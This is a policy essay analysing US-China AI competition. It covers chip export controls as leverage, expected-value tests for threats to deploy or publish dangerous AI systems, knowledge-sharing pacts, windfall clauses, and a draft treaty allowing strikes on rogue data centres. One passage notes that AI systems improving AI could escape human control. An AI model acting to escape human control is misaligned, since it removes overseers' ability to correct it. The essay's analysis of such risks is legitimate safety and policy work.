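Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make a more forceful proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to hold back China's AI progress by cutting off what it depends on. The United States should use that threat to obtain a deal under which both countries slow down. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March 2025), they had argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for the United States. They still want cooperation, but now think it may take pressure to get it.

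China has a lot to lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. They learn from American models through distillation, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and use American chips. Chip controls would cut off only some of this help, so carrying out a threat to double the gap would probably require action against distillation too.

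A threat to throttle China needs less commitment to be believable than a threat to deploy a dangerous AI system, because throttling would do most of its damage to the target, while deployment could ruin everyone, including whoever made the threat. Many American officials would like to hold China back even if it agreed to everything, so the threat to throttle is what Schelling calls a warning, a statement of what one has reason to do anyway. Throttling can also start small and increase gradually. Unlike publishing a model's weights, it is partly reversible, since the United States can lift a restriction later, though China would not get back the months it had lost.

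Unlike a demand for safety investment, this one would have the United States slow down as well, so China would get something besides relief from the pressure. The United States would also have to concede more, and its president has refused to slow down at all.

China's main worry would be whether the pressure would stop if it accepted a deal. Suppose severe controls would do China 30 units of harm, and slowing down under a deal would do 12, net of what China gains from an American slowdown. If China sees a 90% chance of severe controls after refusing, the expected harm from refusing is 27. If accepting cuts that chance to 20%, the expected harm from accepting is 12 + 6 = 18, and China should take the deal. But if China sees a 70% chance that American politicians will keep the controls anyway, the expected harm from accepting is 12 + 21 = 33, and it should refuse. The more American politicians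 want to hold China back as an end in itself, the more easily China will believe the threat of controls and the less it will believe a promise to drop them.

If the United States and China agreed to slow equally, China might remain six months behind indefinitely, which Goldstein and Salib say it would not accept. If the deal let China catch up, American critics would call it a surrender. The two countries might avoid both problems by agreeing on what safety work must precede each stage of development, so that either could reach the next stage first.

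### The November chip rule

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that could provide much of the necessary pressure. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes its three aims. The rule makes chip smuggling harder by requiring licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad that use American chips. It also closes loopholes that could let Chinese companies have chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

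ChinaTalk estimates that rented computers supply about two fifths of China's AI computing power. If the United States started with ten times China's computing power and China lost everything it rents, the American advantage would rise to nearly 17 times. The effect may be smaller because, as one ChinaTalk guest warned, Chinese companies might rent computers inside the United States instead. Investors still took the rule seriously. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

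The United States did not announce the rule as a threat or offer to lift it if China did more about AI safety. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* presents it as a response to public anger over Nvidia's sales to companies suspected of diverting chips to China. The administration also designed the rule to avoid antagonising China too much, because Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen. So the United States was already using its control over chips in November, but for reasons other than AI safety.

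Using chip controls as leverage for any purpose is fairly new. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that governments used to relax export controls when the security risk changed, not in return for concessions. In August 2025, the Trump administration let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China if they gave the US Treasury 15% of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) notes that Trump had first asked for 20%.

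That December he approved sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese alternative. He seems to have won nothing from China in return, according to Phillips-Robins (2025) in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*. Phillips-Robins suggested releasing the chips slowly and using each shipment as leverage. That method would suit a safety agreement, since the United States could stop the shipments if China stopped complying. But China avoided the H200 to develop its own chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, so the United States can't get much in exchange for it.

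China has leverage of its own. It supplies rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles, drones and other advanced products. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China retaliated so effectively that he backed down. Under the truce that followed, China kept supplying rare earths in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also depend on Chinese components, so a serious attempt at throttling could slow American AI development too.

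### Should the United States get further ahead first?

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that the leading companies can slow down and spend months on safety without letting an authoritarian government overtake them. Anthropic makes a similar case in its essay on AI leadership in 2028, where it attributes the democracies' advantage in computing power to their own innovation and to export controls.

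ChinaTalk's study of a possible American slowdown points out that each improvement in AI requires several times more computing power than the last. Even a tenfold advantage over Chinese developers is more than three doublings, so American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only one doubling. If they also held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The gap between the two countries might hardly change. The United States could therefore regulate its companies without a deal with China, and would not be desperate for one.

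The American lead in AI chips will not last indefinitely. In 2024 and 2025, China imported about 90 advanced machines a year for printing circuits on chips. At that rate, the policy researcher Nick Brown writes in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China could approach or match American production of AI chips within a decade. Brown wants to cut off those imports, which he thinks could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s. Someone who hoped to trade the advantage away could instead conclude that the best time to offer China a deal is while American chips are still hard to replace.

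Some hawks would reject any deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China wants international controls on AI because it intends to cheat while the Americans obey, and because it knows it is behind. The risk of cheating is a reason to require strict inspections, or to reject a deal if inspections prove impossible. But China's being behind would favour bargaining, since a country that is behind has good reason to want the leader to slow down.

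The strongest objection to getting ahead first is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. She asked how large a lead they had in mind and got no clear answer. She thinks the wish for a bigger lead comes as much from anxiety about China as from evidence about Chinese models, so widening the gap doesn't remove the anxiety. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation.

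Some ways of widening the lead are themselves dangerous. Qian lists AI systems that improve AI among the methods Americans might use to pull ahead, but Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that this process could escape human control. A government that relied on it to gain bargaining power would be taking the same risk it hoped to reduce by bargaining, while chip controls avoid that problem.

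Export controls may encourage China to race. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that China's developers push so hard partly because they depend on scarce foreign resources, and that tighter controls deepen this dependence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not appear, from its public behaviour, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that constant American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard cuts corners when it has a fair chance of winning but expects to lose if it waits. Moderate controls could put China in that position.

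The case for leading from strength would be much better if the United States said which inspections and limits on development it wanted from China, which chip controls it would lift in return, and how much it would slow its own development. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as caught between trading its controls away and enforcing them strictly, and considers a mixture of the two more likely than either. A mixture could work if the United States enforced the controls until China met stated conditions. If it simply wavered between selling chips and restricting them, China would do better to wait for the next policy change than to make concessions to get one.

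## When does coercion do worse than a deal without threats?

A threat that would probably succeed can still be a bad bet for the world, because bystanders share the damage if it fails. A simple test compares the likely gain with the likely damage. Let *p* be the chance that the target complies, and *S* the harm that its extra safety work would prevent. Let *c* be the chance that the threatener deploys after a refusal, and *H* the harm from that deployment. The threat is worth making only if

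*pS* > (1 − *p*)*cH*

Suppose a developer's threat has a 60% chance of working, and the safety work it secures would prevent 10 units of harm. If the target refuses, there is a 50% chance that the developer will deploy a system that does 5 units of harm a year. The developer can switch the system off after a year if it runs on the developer's own computers, but the harm might continue for twenty years if the developer publishes the weights.

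| | Switched off after a year | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if deployed (*H*) | 5 | 100 |
| Expected gain (*pS*) | 6 | 6 |
| Expected damage ((1 − *p*)*cH*) | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of compliance needed to pass | 20% | 83% |

The threat passes easily when the developer can reverse the deployment, with a net result of 5, and fails badly when it can't, with a net result of −14. A firmer commitment widens the difference. If the developer were certain to deploy after a refusal, and this raised the chance of compliance to 75%, the net results would be 6.25 and −17.5 respectively.

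If the safety work would itself help prevent a permanent catastrophe, irreversible harm counts on both sides. Suppose the work would lower the chance of that catastrophe by 4 percentage points and deployment would raise it by 20. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, and the threat passes if the chance of compliance is above 71%. Unlike publishing weights, though, a safety programme is reversible, because the target can cancel it next year. If the target abandoned the work after it had lowered the risk by only 1 point, the chance of compliance would have to be above 91%.

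The gain is also easy to overstate. It should include only work that the target would not have done anyway, minus any safety lost when the target or the threatener takes bigger risks because its systems are safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes this risk compensation. The threatener may also break its promise and deploy after the target complies. In the example with published weights, a 10% chance of this would add 6 units of expected damage, which would cancel the entire gain.

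A self-interested developer will make some threats that fail this test. If it bore only 5 of the 100 units of harm, its own expected loss would be 1 unit instead of 20, so it could gain overall even if it received only a fifth of the benefit of the safety work.

### Costs that arise even when the target gives in

A threat to deploy AI alone requires a system that is ready or nearly ready, so anyone who joins the race to gain leverage adds a competitor. In Gan's model, each additional lab makes the others race harder, even if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also found that participants tended to respond to a rival's recklessness with their own. The strongest objection is that a leading lab would have built the system for profit anyway, so its threat adds little speed. This applies to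 an existing leader, but not to a government that starts a crash programme to gain leverage.

Complying may also invite further demands. In the earlier example, where the target loses 6 by complying and would lose 30 from deployment, it should comply if refusing carries more than a 20% risk of deployment. If each act of compliance brings a 50% chance of another demand of the same size, the expected loss from complying doubles to 12 and the threshold rises to 40%. A second demand for useful safety work still makes the world safer, even though the target resents it. The world loses when the threatener starts demanding things that mainly help it win, such as the target's research secrets.

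A frightened target might spend its money on guarding its own data centres, sabotaging the threatener's, or trying to overtake the threatener. Some defensive spending, such as repairing software that a dangerous system could attack, protects bystanders as well as the target. A threatener could ask for this kind of work, but it can't easily stop the target from paying for sabotage too.

### Would anyone contribute without pressure?

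The strongest case for coercion is that voluntary promises achieve so little that all these drawbacks are worth accepting. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The audits could reduce risk, but in his model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

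Yet self-interest alone can restrain rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is high enough, the leading firm advances only a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rivals find out.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could similarly lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, winning safely is worth 1, and a state's safety level is 0.85 if it races and 1 under a moratorium. In a contest between two equally matched states where the loser gets nothing, a joint moratorium gives each state an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If a state racing alone is sure to win, and 0.85 means an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, racing alone is worth 0.85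 minus 15% of the loss from a disaster. Each state would therefore prefer the moratorium if its loss from a disaster were more than about 2.3 times its gain from victory.

A threat to deploy a dangerous AI system works best on states and companies that already believe in the danger, and these are also the easiest to persuade without threats. A state or company that thinks the danger is small will not hold back out of self-interest, but it also has little reason to fear the threatener's system, except as a competitor.

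### Drexler's coercive cooperation

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, looks for a form of pressure with fewer of these drawbacks. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that advanced AI could let great powers defend themselves without threatening each other. AI could design defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with inspection systems that reveal whether a rival is preparing to attack.

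Drexler gives illustrative payoffs for two states that each seek either cooperation or domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could gain or lose 100. He thinks states choose this gamble because they wrongly believe that stable defence is impossible, because their armed forces and governments are organised around winning, and because they don't trust each other.

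Coercive cooperation means pushing a state past these obstacles towards an outcome that is good for it too. Drexler prefers warnings, in Schelling's sense, to threats. One state would publish detailed evidence that a defensive arrangement could work, and point out that an unrestrained arms race might destroy both sides. Some officials in the other state would probably agree, so open confrontation could backfire. He also welcomes the other state putting the same pressure on the first.

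Under Drexler's payoffs, even a state certain that its rival would cooperate would get more by seeking domination (100) than by cooperating (95). If a state caught cheating ended up in an arms race worth zero on average, inspections with a 5% chance of catching it would be enough to remove this temptation. But Drexler acknowledges that his figures may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy. If that pleasure raised the value of domination to 150, inspections would need about a 37% chance of catching it.

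The approach avoids some of the problems of an ordinary threat. Nobody has to build a dangerous system to warn about one, and a target that benefits from the arrangement has less reason to see it as the first of many demands. Drexler also wants states to spend more on defence, provided the defences can't be used to attack. Defence companies would keep their contracts, which should weaken their opposition.

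The drawbacks of coercion return if the other state refuses. Drexler argues that a state which understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it may have hostile intentions, so its rival would naturally step up its military preparations. But an outsider can't easily tell hostility from doubt. Suppose one state in five is hostile and always refuses, while half of the others refuse because they don't believe the technology will work. Two thirds of the states that refuse would then be sceptics, and a military build-up would give them a reason to race. Drexler concedes that threats can have "toxic side-effects" and would still be available to states. His proposal is safer than a threat to deploy as long as the pressure consists of evidence and diplomacy, but it loses much of that advantage once the pressure turns into an arms build-up.

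### Sharing knowledge with a rival

The leader in a technology race could also give its rival a reason to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact between two states trying to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives lasting advantages to whoever makes it first. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power safely.

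Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and both race.

The leader gains because it no longer risks being overtaken. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a steady supply of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries untested technology and the laggard receives designs that already work.

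Whether the pact holds depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Losing the race is four times as bad as winning it is good. If the laggard is only one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of catching up. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win without giving anything away. Both prefer the pact only when the laggard is two discoveries behind.

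Lower stakes don't necessarily make a pact more likely. When the loss from defeat shrinks to the size of the gain from victory, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer it. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a pact, and if they are worth a great deal, no gap allows an agreement. The gap is measured in discoveries, not months, so this example can't show whether the present American lead over China is the right size.

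The pact can survive some secrecy. A laggard that could hide its research might still keep to the pact if the breakthrough was far off or if accidents were likely and costly, partly because an accident would reveal the cheating. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share something on a fixed schedule. But the leader might then run out of things to share after a spell of bad luck, and the laggard couldn't tell this from cheating.

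The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those that had it and those that didn't. Several of them could have built one, so the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. The precedent is encouraging, but Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. Sharing knowledge about AI could also speed up a later race.

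In Gan's model, complete openness would work even better than a limited pact. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some research private, and the research they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

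The knowledge-sharing pact still involves a threat. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could start racing again. Unlike a threat to release a dangerous system, this one is meant only to keep the leader in an exchange that benefits both, and the laggard would want to follow through if the leader stopped sharing.

### Paying rivals to be careful

Offering the laggard money instead of knowledge can fail because payments let the gap grow. If both sides expect the leader to stop paying once it is six discoveries ahead, the laggard would do better to resume racing at five, while it still has some chance of winning. The leader, foreseeing this, would stop paying at five, so the laggard would resume at four, and so on until the two never make a deal. The recipient doubts that the payments will last, whereas in Ecuador's case the donors doubted the recipient. Stafford and Trager find that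 payments can still work, particularly when discoveries are rare and the laggard expects many years of income before the payments end.

They also suggest how a charity or an international body that cares about safety could use its money. Such an organisation can't credibly threaten to race recklessly, because it would hate to do so, but it could promise to help the safest developer if others cut corners. If the promise deterred the other developers, the organisation would never have to spend the money.

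*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed by what participants save by not racing. The fund would speed up safety research until no state had reason to join a race that it expected to leave it worse off, which would close Tan's "suicide region". This avoids coercion, but racers who expect to win everything may see little reason to take part.

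A windfall clause is a promise to give away much of any enormous AI profits. It reduces the prize for winning instead of paying anyone in advance. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that firms don't leave the sacrifice to others.

In their main example, two firms without a clause face a 23% chance of disaster, and each expects a payoff of 0.58, where 1 is the value of winning safely. If both promise to give everything away, neither has a reason to cut corners and the risk disappears. Each firm gains from signing if it values the donations at more than 0.58. With five firms under the same conditions, the chance of disaster without a clause rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33, so each firm gains from signing if it values the donations at more than 0.33.

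Firms are therefore more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, but Bova and colleagues advise governments against making it more dangerous on purpose. The negotiations might fail and leave everyone facing the extra risk, and firms might not trust a government that had created it. The same advice applies to a developer that hopes to frighten its rivals into an agreement.

They also find that firms usually still prefer the clause to no clause after learning who is ahead, although the leader would like to weaken it. A windfall clause is therefore a promising way to make a race safer before anyone has won. Enforcing it afterwards is harder, and it is a poor guarantee of what the winner will do, because the winner may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep its money.

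### A US–China agreement that binds everyone else

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

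The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the higher limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so the draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable.

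Each side would check on the other through its own intelligence services and a joint technical body. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. It would also have to protect whistleblowers, and other members would offer them asylum.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that any such agreement must leave each country enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. If discovering a secret project took four months and responding took three, the agreement would meet this condition only if the cheat needed more than seven months to gain a decisive lead. The countries have less time when they are more evenly matched, because a small advance can then put either one ahead. A knowledge-sharing pact also fails when the country behind is too close to the leader, so the best time for either kind of deal may be before China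 catches up.

Much of the draft concerns countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. Members would therefore deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment for making them. If an outsider pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets and refuse visas. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, much as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

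Leaving would not end the pressure. A member would first have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face an attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

The draft allows an attack only if it is necessary and proportionate, and requires it to stop when the danger has passed. The attacker must publicly explain the attack's purpose and may not use it to take territory or change a government. An executive council reviews each attack, but its only initial members are the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. Either of them could block a ruling against itself, and any other country under attack would have no vote.

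So this deal replaces coercion between the two leading powers with joint coercion of everybody else. It still has one advantage over a threat to deploy alone, because destroying a rogue project's chips removes the danger that the project created, whereas releasing a hazardous system adds to it. But a strike could start a war, and the expected-value test would have to include that harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

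### Who may put other people at risk?

A threat can pass the expected-value test and still be unfair. If compliance were 90% likely in the example with published weights, the expected gain would be 9 and the expected damage 5. A small country that received a tenth of the gain and half of the damage would expect to lose 1.6, while the world as a whole would expect to gain 4. Someone who cares only about the total would approve, but others would object that the threatener is using the small country's safety as leverage without its consent.

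One way to meet that objection is to require that everyone exposed to the risk can expect to benefit, through compensation if necessary. But a promise of compensation means little if the harm is extinction or the threatener could not pay. Asking affected countries to consent would be fairer, but a threatener that could get their consent could probably also negotiate an agreement without threats.

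Some threats might be justified as self-defence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the one behaving coercively, and that a threat to stop it can be proportionate. This argument is much stronger for a state that threatens to stop a dangerous project than for a developer that threatens to create a danger itself. A rival's carelessness might justify interfering with its project, but it doesn't justify endangering third parties.

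A private company answers mainly to its owners and would profit from the deployment it threatens, whereas a government at least answers to some of the people it puts at risk and can make treaties with the governments of others. A company can honestly warn others about what it expects to happen, but announcing a release in advance doesn't justify it if the release would be wrong.
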